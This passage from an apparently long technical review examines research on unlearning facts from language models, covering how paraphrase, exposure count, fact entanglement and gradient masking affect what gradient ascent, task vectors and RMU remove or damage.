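For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough by itself. A finetuned model can therefore retrieve a fact just before answering, even when the activations at the name contain no information about it. An algorithm that removed the fact only at the name might not prevent this, so the name is a less complete target than the biography probes suggest.

### Facts that a model has but can't reach

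Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that if a model has memorized text word for word, finetuning may never enable it to extract the facts. This seems too pessimistic for models that have already learned from ordinary text. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-1.5B memorize 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as "mother", with a meaningless token in place of the relation. They then finetuned it for one pass on 50 of the facts for each relation, using a single normal wording. Its accuracy on the remaining facts reached 76%, and models that had memorized more thoroughly generalized better.

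These facts were easier to extract than Anya's employer. Each consisted only of a name, the token and the answer, so the answer came almost directly after the name, as birth dates did in the biographies. The model had also already learned what a mother was. Still, the result shows that finetuning can sometimes make a fact extractable even when the model memorized it by rote.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give a stronger demonstration in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained one copy of a small pretrained model on plain statements of the capitals of invented countries, and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, all written as statements. Each could complete "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. Given "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the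 first copy was right 0% of the time and the second 97.7%.

The first copy had nevertheless learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its activations at the last token before the answer with those from the successful wording, its accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the activations at the country's name had no effect. A model that can't answer one form of question after attempted unlearning may therefore still store the fact and have lost only a way to retrieve it.

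The kind of variety matters too. Jang and colleagues found that showing the model 5% of facts in other request forms raised accuracy on the list form to 38% for facts written only as statements. The same share of paraphrased statements raised it to only 0.3%. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on one repeated statement answered direct and paraphrased questions accurately. More repetition did not consistently help them apply the fact, combine it with others or reason about counterfactuals, but training on varied examples did. In such models, variety seems to matter more for using a fact than for recalling it, and the ability to use a fact is part of what separates belief from extractable knowledge.

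### When paraphrase helps

Studies closer to real pretraining found smaller benefits from rewording. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model and inserted passages about invented subjects into its training data. They trained it on each passage ten times, either repeating the exact text or using a new paraphrase each time. Exact copies produced larger immediate gains, even on reworded tests, but they faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions were about equal.

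*Hubble* (2025) also reports mixed results for paraphrasing, using a set of models built to study memorization. Its tests recovered personal details from models pretrained on paraphrased biographies, but less reliably than from models pretrained on the originals. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, did not generate the details at all.

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tried to explain the disagreement. They collected 36 documents too recent to be in the OLMo-2 models' training data: 12 computer science papers, 12 court opinions and 12 medical case reports. Then they continued training models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, adding text about the documents to every batch for 100 steps. They compared four versions of this text, each with the same number of tokens: the original documents, the originals plus nine paraphrases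 of each, a mixture that also included "auxiliary views", and auxiliary views alone. Auxiliary views are blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages that explain the same content in a new way, much like the documents used in SDF.

Whether paraphrase helped depended on three things:

- **Exposures.** With 64 sequences per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the originals improved for about 20 exposures and then got sharply worse as it overfitted. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40.
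- **Model size.** Paraphrase helped models with 7 billion parameters or more, and slightly harmed the model with 1 billion.
- **Batch size.** Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which also limits overfitting. At a batch size of 256, the originals did nearly as well as paraphrases on questions that required inference, and for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models they did better on factual recall.

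At a batch size of 1,024, in a setting that closely imitated the original pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter model, paraphrase had no consistent benefit. Auxiliary views did:

| Training text | Factual questions | Inference questions | Log probability of factual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
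| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

The questions were multiple-choice, and a log probability closer to zero is better. The model trained only on auxiliary views was best at choosing the right answer but worst of the trained models at completing factual sentences based closely on the originals. Its success probably did not come from leaked answers, since the auxiliary views contained only 33% of the exact phrases the factual tests asked for, compared with 70% for the originals.

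Lee and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96 and Chang and colleagues used 2,048, so the two studies lie on opposite sides of the range where paraphrase stops helping. Batch size is a plausible explanation for their different results, because Lee and colleagues varied it within a single set-up, but they used only six documents and did not rerun either earlier experiment. The earlier studies also differed in other ways, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch with hundreds of exposures and scored answers to questions, whereas Chang and colleagues used ten exposures and measured probabilities.

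Lee and colleagues also measured how far training moved the weights in the network's feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located much of a model's factual memory. Training on paraphrases moved the weights further than training on the originals, and adding auxiliary views reduced the movement. An unlearning algorithm might have more to undo after training on paraphrases, or the extra movement might have little to do with the facts. Lee and colleagues did not try to remove what their models had learned, so we can't tell which. Chang and colleagues measured forgetting, but only the gradual kind that happens as training continues on other text.

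## Unlearning facts taught in one wording or in three

To test how rewording affects unlearning, Wu and colleagues taught language models the same invented facts in one wording or in three, tried to remove some, and measured how much of the rest the models lost. Their June 2025 preprint reported that varied restatements make unlearning more effective. The final paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, adds that they can also make it less effective, depending on which facts are reworded.

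### The facts and the four training sets

Eval-DU+, one of the study's two datasets, contains 862 facts about 100 invented people, including Reid Perry and his relatives. Each fact is a family relationship or a person's birth year, birthplace or job. The other dataset, TOFU+, reuses Maini and colleagues' question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each author. Each pair counts as one fact. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase every sentence in Eval-DU+ and every pair in TOFU+ several times. Training, unlearning and testing each use different wordings.

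They then made four training sets from each dataset. All four contain the same facts:

- **One wording throughout.** Every fact has a single wording, picked at random from three.
- **Forget set in three.** The facts to be removed have three wordings and the rest have one.
- **Retain set in three.** The facts to be kept have three wordings and the rest have one.
- **Everything in three.**

Wu and colleagues finetuned Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B on both datasets and the smaller Gemma2-2B on Eval-DU+ only, giving five model-dataset pairs. In Eval-DU+, the forget set is 100 randomly chosen facts. To remove the target facts, they used either gradient ascent for up to 75 steps or task vectors with a scaling factor of up to 10. They ran each method with either one or three new "deletion wordings" of every target fact. This gives four removal procedures for each of the five pairs, so any two training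 sets can be compared 20 times.

The two datasets score knowledge differently. For an Eval-DU+ sentence, the score is the probability that the model gives to the keyword that comes last. In "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", that keyword is "father", so the model sees both names and has to supply the relationship. For TOFU+ the score is

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|},$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ is one reference answer of $|a|$ tokens. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It is a strict test, because a model that gives the right information in a different sentence may still give this exact sentence a low probability.

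### Norm-AUC

Suppose that at some strength of unlearning the average score is $U$ on the forget set and $R$ on the retain set, and that these scores were $U_0$ and $R_0$ before unlearning. Wu and colleagues divide each score by its starting value, which gives $u = U/U_0$ and $r = R/R_0$. They plot $r$ against $u$ for every strength they tried. Norm-AUC is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 r\,du.$$

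Here is a made-up curve with three points.

| Unlearning steps | Forget score | Retain score | $u$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the points are joined with straight lines, the average height is 0.35 between $u = 0$ and $u = 0.5$, and 0.85 between $u = 0.5$ and $u = 1$. Norm-AUC is the area under these lines, $0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.60$. If the model had lost both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, the points would lie on the diagonal and the area would be 0.5. A method that erased the whole forget set and damaged nothing else would score 1.

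On a curve of this shape, Norm-AUC equals $0.25 + h/2$, where $h$ is the share of retained knowledge left when half the target knowledge is gone. A score of 0.62 then means 74% is left, and a score of 0.56 means 62%. Each difference of 0.01 in the score corresponds to two percentage points in $h$.

### Results

In the table, "GA" is gradient ascent, "TV" is task vectors, and the number after each is the number of deletion wordings per fact.

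| Model and dataset | Facts taught in three wordings | GA, 1 | GA, 3 | TV, 1 | TV, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| | Forget set | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| | Retain set | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| | All | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | None | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| | Forget set | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
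| | Retain set | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| | All | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | None | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | Forget set | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| | Retain set | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| | All | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, Eval-DU+ | None | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | Forget set | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| | Retain set | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
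| | All | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, TOFU+ | None | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| | Forget set | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| | Retain set | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| | All | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Compared with using one wording throughout, rewording only the forget set lowered Norm-AUC in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3-4B on Eval-DU+, where one score rose from 0.66 to 0.67. Rewording only the retain set raised Norm-AUC in 19 comparisons and left it unchanged in one, while rewording everything raised it in 18 and left it unchanged in two. Many of these differences are small. For Llama2-7B on Eval-DU+ with gradient ascent and one deletion wording, the only sizeable effect is the drop from 0.62 to 0.56 when the forget set alone has three wordings.

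Averaging each training set's 20 scores gives a simpler picture:

| | Retain set in one wording | Retain set in three |
|---|---|---|
| **Forget set in one wording** | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| **Forget set in three** | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Wu and colleagues got similar results with gradient difference on Llama2-7B, except on Eval-DU+, where rewording everything raised the method's Norm-AUC by at most 0.003.

The one-sided effects make sense if rewording makes a fact sturdier, meaning slower to decay during unlearning, whichever set it belongs to. As a rough model, suppose that scores decay exponentially as unlearning proceeds, at rate $a$ for the forget set and $b$ for the retain set. Then $r = u^{b/a}$, and

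$$\text{Norm-AUC} = \int_0^1 u^{b/a}\,du = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose rewording a fact divides its rate of decay by some $k > 1$. Rewording the forget set then lowers the score by replacing $a$ with $a/k$, while rewording the retain set raises it by replacing $b$ with $b/k$. Rewording both sets leaves the score unchanged because $k$ cancels out.

So sturdiness alone predicts no benefit from rewording everything, but the average rose from 0.61 to 0.64. This is the result that might need better-organized storage to explain it. Rewording the forget set lowered the average by 0.03 when the retain set had one wording, but by less than 0.01 when the retain set had three.

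"Easier" is relative here, because removal did heavy damage in all four cases. Norm-AUC covers the whole curve, including settings at which the model has forgotten very little. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how much retained knowledge was left once the forget score had fallen to a fixed low level, which was 0.1 for Eval-DU+. These are the results for Llama2-7B:

| Facts taught in three wordings | GA, 1 | GA, 3 | TV, 1 | TV, 3 |
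|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Forget set | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Retain set | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

When only the forget set was taught in three wordings, the model had almost no knowledge left by the time it had forgotten the targets. Teaching everything in three wordings gave little or no advantage in how much knowledge remained. That model started with more knowledge than the model taught in one wording (0.68 against 0.47), but gradient ascent using one wording for deletion left both at about 0.15.

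The deletion text also mattered on Eval-DU+. When Llama2-7B had learned the facts in one wording, using three deletion wordings instead of one raised the task-vector score from 0.62 to 0.69, a larger increase than any change to the training text produced for the same model and method. On TOFU+, the extra deletion wordings made little difference.

### The preprint's headline

In the preprint, Wu and colleagues compared only two of the four training sets, one with a single wording throughout and one with three. They reported that three wordings did at least as well in 44 of 48 comparisons. This doesn't conflict with the final paper, which repeats the comparison and adds the two one-sided cases. In their new abstract for the conference, they leave out the headline result and don't state the direction of the paraphrases' effect.

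The 44 out of 48 overstates the case, however, because half of the comparisons use a different score, an area under the curve without division by starting knowledge. To make all the curves begin at the same place, Wu and colleagues joined each one to the point (1, 1). Suppose that the forget and retain scores both start at $s$, and that Norm-AUC is $N$. The original curve then contributes an area of $s^2N$ and the added line contributes $(1-s^2)/2$, so

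$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + s^2\left(N - \tfrac12\right).$$

When $N$ is above 0.5, a model that starts with more knowledge gets a higher AUC even if its unlearning is no more selective. With $N = 0.62$, a starting score of 0.47 gives an AUC of 0.53, and a starting score of 0.68 gives 0.56. Training on three wordings raises the starting score, so this measure favours it, and it gave the higher AUC in all 24 comparisons that used the measure. For TOFU+, where $s$ is below 0.2, the AUC stays close to 0.5, and the two training sets scored 0.50 and 0.51 every time.

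All four exceptions (five by the preprint's rounded figures) are in the 24 Norm-AUC comparisons. Three of them come from Llama3-8B, which the final paper doesn't include. With new deletion wordings, rewording everything changed that model's Norm-AUC by +0.01, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.02.

Wu and colleagues also scored models on their training wordings. In 39 of 48 comparisons, models taught in three wordings did at least as well as those taught in one. In one of the exceptions, gradient ascent was run on the exact text that Llama2-7B had learned from in TOFU+. On that text, Norm-AUC was 0.90 for the model taught in one wording and 0.78 for the model taught in three. On unseen wordings, the scores were 0.65 and 0.62. Gradient ascent therefore removed the memorized sentence much more effectively than it removed the fact. This may be specific to gradient ascent, since task vectors applied to the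 same text scored 0.64 for one wording and 0.69 for three.

### Variety or exposure

Facts with three wordings also got more training, so the experiment doesn't establish that variety is what makes them harder to unlearn. Wu and colleagues used the same number of epochs (complete passes through the data) for all four training sets. Llama2-7B was trained for five epochs, so it was trained 5 times on a fact with one wording and 15 times on a fact with three. Training on everything in three wordings also took about three times as many weight updates, roughly 810 instead of 270 on Eval-DU+.

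The number of exposures could explain both one-sided effects. If only the forget set has three wordings, the model has seen the facts to be removed three times as often as the facts to be kept. If only the retain set has them, the ratio is reversed. In the exponential model above, $k$ could just as well stand for the effect of extra exposure. The gain from rewording both sets is harder to explain this way, because both get the same number of exposures, but it could come from the longer training.

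Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by keeping the total number of exposures per person constant. Wu and colleagues did not include the equivalent, a model trained 15 times on a single wording of each fact. In their discussion of related work, they describe what they studied as "frequency effects".

### How much of this could be chance

The final paper reports no error bars or results from repeated training runs. Finetuning took 6 to 12 hours on two GPUs, and each round of unlearning and evaluation took another 4 to 8 hours, so repeating everything would have taken a lot of computing time.

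Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, explain why this matters. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. If researchers train $I$ models with different seeds and unlearn from each one $J$ times, the variance of their average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{J}\,\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}\right),$$

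where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to the unlearning seed. With only one trained model, no number of unlearning runs can get rid of $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. In image classification, Lanyon and colleagues found that this term was the larger one for most unlearning methods, and they report that the problem also affects language models.

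The four scores in each row of the main results table appear to come from the same trained model. If that model were unusually easy or hard to unlearn from, all four would shift together, so it is safer to treat the 20 comparisons as five, one for each pair of model and dataset. The average change went in the reported direction for all five pairs, whether Wu and colleagues reworded the forget set, the retain set or everything. If a given kind of rewording had no effect, all five would go that way by chance one time in 32. For rewording everything, adding Llama3-8B with new deletion wordings makes it five out of six, and at least five of six would go that way by chance about one time in nine.

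The evidence for a difference between the two one-sided training sets is much stronger. In all 20 comparisons, Norm-AUC was higher when only the retain set was reworded than when only the forget set was, by at least 0.04 and by 0.07 on average.

A difference of 0.01 means little, partly because of how the curves were drawn. For Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on Eval-DU+, each task-vector curve was drawn from six strengths, with none between 1 and 5 or between 5 and 10. The gradient-ascent curves have more points, but the later ones may be less reliable. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with four seeds on Qwen2.5-1.5B, confidence intervals were narrow for the first few unlearning steps and then widened steadily.

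### What the scores measure

Before unlearning in TOFU+, Llama2-7B gave its training answers an average score of 0.99, but on unseen wordings it scored only 0.12 after training on one wording and 0.16 after training on three. Even these low scores probably overstate its knowledge of the facts, because a model that knew nothing about an author would still give a fair probability to ordinary words such as "is" and "the".

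This could produce part of the gain from rewording everything. If unlearning damages a model's general fluency equally on forget and retain questions, the part of the score that reflects fluency moves Norm-AUC toward 0.5, and moves it further when factual knowledge makes up less of the score. Three wordings add factual knowledge, so Norm-AUC could rise even if the facts were no easier to separate. The same might happen to a lesser degree on Eval-DU+, where few words fit after "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his". Scores for the models before finetuning would show how much to subtract, but the paper doesn't give them.

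It is also unclear which TOFU+ facts Wu and colleagues removed. The forget set was all 40 facts about two authors according to the preprint, but 40 facts drawn at random from 198 authors according to the final paper. Yet the Llama2-7B scores for one and three wordings are identical in both versions. Removing everything about two people is a different task from removing scattered facts about many, especially if a model stores an author's facts together.

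A high score on Eval-DU+ isn't evidence of contraction, because many of the family facts that Wu, Yadav and colleagues invented follow from others. The forget set is a random 100 of the 862 facts, so for any fact in it, each other fact has a nearly 90% chance of being in the retain set. If the model is supposed to forget who Reid Perry's father is, it may well be supposed to remember facts that imply the answer, and remembering them raises its Norm-AUC.

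### From finetuning to real training data

Wu and colleagues suggest that rewording everything helps because the models then store the facts in a more organized way, but they left the mechanism to future work and did not look inside their models. Probes like Allen-Zhu and Li's could test this explanation. They could also show whether rewording only the retain set changed how the models stored the forget set, as the results with "celebrity" biographies suggest it might.

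All the models learned the invented facts in a short finetuning run after pretraining. Wu and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to pretraining but lacked the resources to test this. They point out that the Eval-DU+ models trained with the same loss as in pretraining, which gives their expectation some support. But their batches held 16 or 32 short texts, all about the invented people. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrase helped learning less as batches grew and filled with unrelated text, and any benefit for unlearning might shrink too.

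The paper's advice is to add paraphrases during finetuning to make later removal easier. On these results, that works only if the developer paraphrases both the facts to be kept and those that someone may later want removed. On the web, a famous fact appears in many wordings and an obscure one in few, so a request to remove the famous fact is more like rewording the forget set alone. Maini and colleagues expect most requests to concern private people who appear in only a few documents, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. That is closer to rewording only the retain set, where removal was most selective. But a Wikipedia article usually states many facts about a person within a few paragraphs, whereas each training text in these experiments stated a single fact. When Wu and colleagues taught the facts in longer passages instead, selective removal became much harder.

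## Removing facts that are bound up with facts to be kept

The comparison of one wording with three varied only the number of restatements, since every training text stated a single fact. In further experiments, Wu and colleagues used three versions of every fact and varied how much text each fact shared with others. This overlap is a form of entanglement, the degree to which knowledge to be removed and knowledge to be kept share text, representations or parameters.

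### Facts woven into one paragraph

Wu and colleagues grouped the 862 Eval-DU+ facts by person and had GPT-4o summarize each person's facts in a paragraph, in several versions that ordered the information differently. One version begins "Richard Perry, born in 1956 in Maryland, works as an airline pilot", and the next sentence names his wife and four of his children. After finetuning models on three versions of each paragraph, they tried to remove the same 100 random facts as before, an average of one per paragraph. The sentences used for deletion and testing still stated one fact each.

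They also tried two variations. In the first, the forget set was every fact about 10 randomly chosen people, so each paragraph contained only facts to remove or only facts to keep. In the second, the forget set was the original 100 facts, but the paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence, such as "Parker Ross is the wife of Richard Perry."

The table gives Norm-AUC, where 0.5 means the model loses both sets at the same rate. The second column shows results for gradient ascent with one deletion wording, and the other columns average all four removal procedures.

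| Training text and target (Eval-DU+) | Llama2-7B, one procedure | Llama2-7B, average | Gemma2-2B, average | Qwen3-4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact per text, scattered facts removed | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Woven paragraphs, scattered facts removed | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Woven paragraphs, whole paragraphs removed | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Separate sentences in a paragraph, scattered facts removed | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

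Unlearning was barely selective when paragraphs combined facts. When gradient ascent had lowered Llama2-7B's forget score to 0.1, its retain score was 0.11. In all 20 comparisons across both datasets, combining facts gave a lower score than stating them one at a time, by 0.13 on average. Rewording had a smaller effect, with an average gap of 0.07 between rewording only the retain set and rewording only the forget set.

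The number of weight updates doesn't explain this. Finetuning Llama2-7B on paragraphs took about 75 updates, against roughly 810 for single sentences, but the paragraphs with separate sentences took equally few and still scored 0.61. Those paragraphs also had the same forget set and three versions, so the difference was in how the text combined the facts.

That improvement may have another explanation. A woven paragraph might say that "he" is the father of four people, while the deletion and test sentences name both the father and the child. Separate sentences look much more like the deletion sentences, which may have made the facts learned from them easier to remove with gradient ascent.

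The whole-paragraph result is harder to interpret because the forget set is different. Wu and colleagues did not test removing everything about 10 people from a model taught one fact per text, so the gain could come from forgetting entire people and have little to do with paragraphs. The gain also disappears on the other measure, since Llama2-7B's retain score was again 0.11 once the forget score reached 0.1. Gradient difference, which trains on the facts to be kept while removing the others, did better. With one deletion wording, it scored 0.63 on whole paragraphs and 0.56 on scattered facts.

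Wu and colleagues suspect that a model taught from texts that weave several facts together learns those facts jointly, so it also loses them jointly. They point to Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can store all of a person's attributes at the tokens of the person's name. But the models taught one fact per text also learned many facts about each name and could still lose some without the others, so a shared name can't fully explain the problem.

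### Measuring overlap inside a network

These experiments entangled the training text, and Wu and colleagues did not check what happened inside the models. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, had earlier measured entanglement in the representations of image classifiers. Let $\phi_i$ be the activations for training image $i$ just before the network's final layer, and let $\mu_F$, $\mu_R$ and $\mu$ be the average activations over the forget set $S_F$, the retain set $S_R$ and all the training data. Their Entanglement Score is

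$$\mathrm{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{i\in S_R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S_F|}\sum_{j\in S_F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The score divides how widely each set spreads around its own centre by how far apart the centres are, so it is high when the sets are spread out and their centres are close together.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by distance from the overall centre and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, these sets had average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. All the unlearning algorithms they tried did worse on the highly entangled set than on the least entangled one, judged by how closely their results matched a retrained model's accuracy. Algorithms that teach the network wrong labels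 for the forget set did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a kept image close to a mislabelled one picks up the wrong label too.

The three forget sets contained different images, which is the weakness of this design. Images near the centre of the data may differ from outlying ones in other ways that affect unlearning, such as how typical they are.

### Six models that keep biology apart to different degrees

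Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this by keeping the data fixed and changing the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, about 3.7% of the text. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an "adjacent" group, and everything else was the retain set. All six models were trained on the same articles, so differences between them could not come from how a fact was worded or which facts appeared near it.

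To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). In every layer, they reserved a small group of weights for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward part. Training then treated each text in one of three ways:

- For biology articles, only the reserved weights changed.
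- For a random 10% of other articles, the program switched the reserved part off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
- For the remaining 90%, training was normal.

The method's inventors intended developers to delete the reserved part afterwards, along with the knowledge it held. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place. They wanted models whose knowledge of biology was mixed with their other knowledge to varying degrees, so they applied the masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training steps.

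They checked the result by running 1,024 articles from each pair of groups through each model, averaging the final-layer activations over each article, and comparing the two sets of averages. They used Zhao and colleagues' score and two standard measures of how different two distributions are, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance. By all three measures, biology moved away from the rest as masking increased, with the biggest jump between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent groups also moved apart, though only a third to a quarter as much, even though the masking treated them identically. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that unlabelled biology in medical and chemical articles caused this.

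They then ran three unlearning methods on each model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** resembles gradient difference, but pushes hardest on the biology tokens that the model predicts most confidently.
- **Weight divergence regularization** trains on the retain set while rewarding the program for moving the weights far from where they started.
- **RMU** scrambles the activations for biology text and holds the others in place.

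They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the model gave the true next token about a third less probability, as a geometric average ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$). The unmasked model had lost roughly 4 times as much on the retain set as the most separated models under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, and 1.3 times as much under weight divergence regularization.

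The result is clearest for ascent, where the three models masked for at least 60% of training differ distinctly from the other three. For weight divergence regularization, the standard errors overlap. Its formula contains no biology text, so it may benefit less from a clean boundary. RMU damaged retained knowledge so little that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model masked for 20% of training did about as well as the most separated ones.

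Retaining knowledge of the adjacent subjects, which none of the methods trained on, is a harder test. The unmasked model lost about four times as much of this knowledge as the separated models under weighted gradient ascent. It also lost more under weight divergence regularization, again with overlapping errors, but there was no clear order under RMU.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking changes the training procedure and may change other properties of the model. For example, masking is designed to confine a subject to a few weights, which might make the subject easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others. They also trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but did not repeat the training, which Lanyon and colleagues warn is a source of variation.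 Still, the text was the same for every model, so these results are stronger evidence than the paragraph experiments for the claim that overlap inside the network causes some of the damage.

### Why damage spreads, and why some spreading is necessary

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses the spread of damage in linear regression, where it is easy to follow. Suppose a model predicts $w\cdot x$ for an example with features $x$, and we run gradient ascent on the squared error for one example $(x_f, y_f)$ to be forgotten. A step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $2\eta\,(w\cdot x_f - y_f)\,x_f$. The prediction for a kept example $x_q$ therefore changes by

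$$2\eta\,(w\cdot x_f - y_f)\,(x_f\cdot x_q).$$

The last factor measures how closely the two examples' features align. If they are perpendicular, the prediction for the kept example doesn't change, and the more they align, the more it changes. Language models are not linear, but damage in them follows a similar pattern. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that performance deteriorates most on the kept examples whose representations in the model are closest to those of the forget set.

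The same applies to restatements. If "The father of Reid Perry is Richard Perry" has features similar to those of "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father", gradient ascent on one also weakens the other. This overlap helps remove the fact, while overlap with other facts damages facts the developer wants to keep. Rewording every fact could help if it increased the overlap among each fact's own wordings more than the overlap between facts, whereas weaving facts into paragraphs could have the opposite effect.

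Unlearning passages of real text can also damage a model's performance on other subjects. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages from 10 subject areas and unlearned each set separately. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B multiplied perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) by 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages in the same subject area and 2.4 on passages from other areas. The same models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively. Two gentler algorithms caused much smaller changes, again largest on the forget set and smallest on other subject areas.

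Su and colleagues could also predict much of this damage before unlearning, using features such as the distance between two sets of passages and how many words they shared. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, their best predictor explained about 80% of the variation in damage across subject areas it had not been trained on.

Facts can become entangled through shared wording even when they have nothing else in common. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Hwan Chang and Hwanhee Lee (2025) concluded that similar sentence structure may matter more for unlearning than a shared subject area or related entities. This limits any claim that the obstacle to unlearning is entanglement rather than wording.

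Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested both whether a model forgot a fact however the question was worded and whether it kept neighbouring facts. In one task, they tried to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 25 facts about the *Challenger* disaster. They asked about each fact directly, in reverse (giving the answer and asking for the event) and indirectly, without naming the disaster. A fact counted as forgotten only if no question recovered it. To test what the model kept, they asked about the shuttle's earlier history, other accidents, and unrelated matters phrased in the same way, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

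On an older set of unlearning data, RMU and gradient difference failed in opposite ways. After RMU, the model kept most of its other knowledge and could answer direct questions about only 4% of the facts it was meant to forget, but reverse questions still recovered all of them. After gradient difference, only 16% of those facts could be recovered by any question, but accuracy fell from 51% to 24% on the facts to be kept, and from 36% to 6% on questions that shared only a sentence form with the forget set.

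Peleg and colleagues then wrote new unlearning data. The forget set included reworded and reversed questions, and the retain set covered related subjects with similar sentence forms and shared words. With this data, gradient difference left only 4% of the target facts recoverable and kept accuracy on the other facts at 45%. RMU hardly improved, and every target fact remained recoverable. So some of the damage that seems inevitable when facts are entangled depends on whether the retain data includes examples that closely resemble the facts being removed.

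### Links among the facts to be removed

In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) studied links within the forget set, rather than the overlap between the forget and retain sets discussed so far. They tried to remove everything about Harry Potter, or about US senators between 2000 and 2010, from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. For each subject, they drew a graph connecting people, places and things mentioned together in the source text. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 connections.

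They scored each question by the entities it mentions:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n} \text{freq}(n) \times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)},$$

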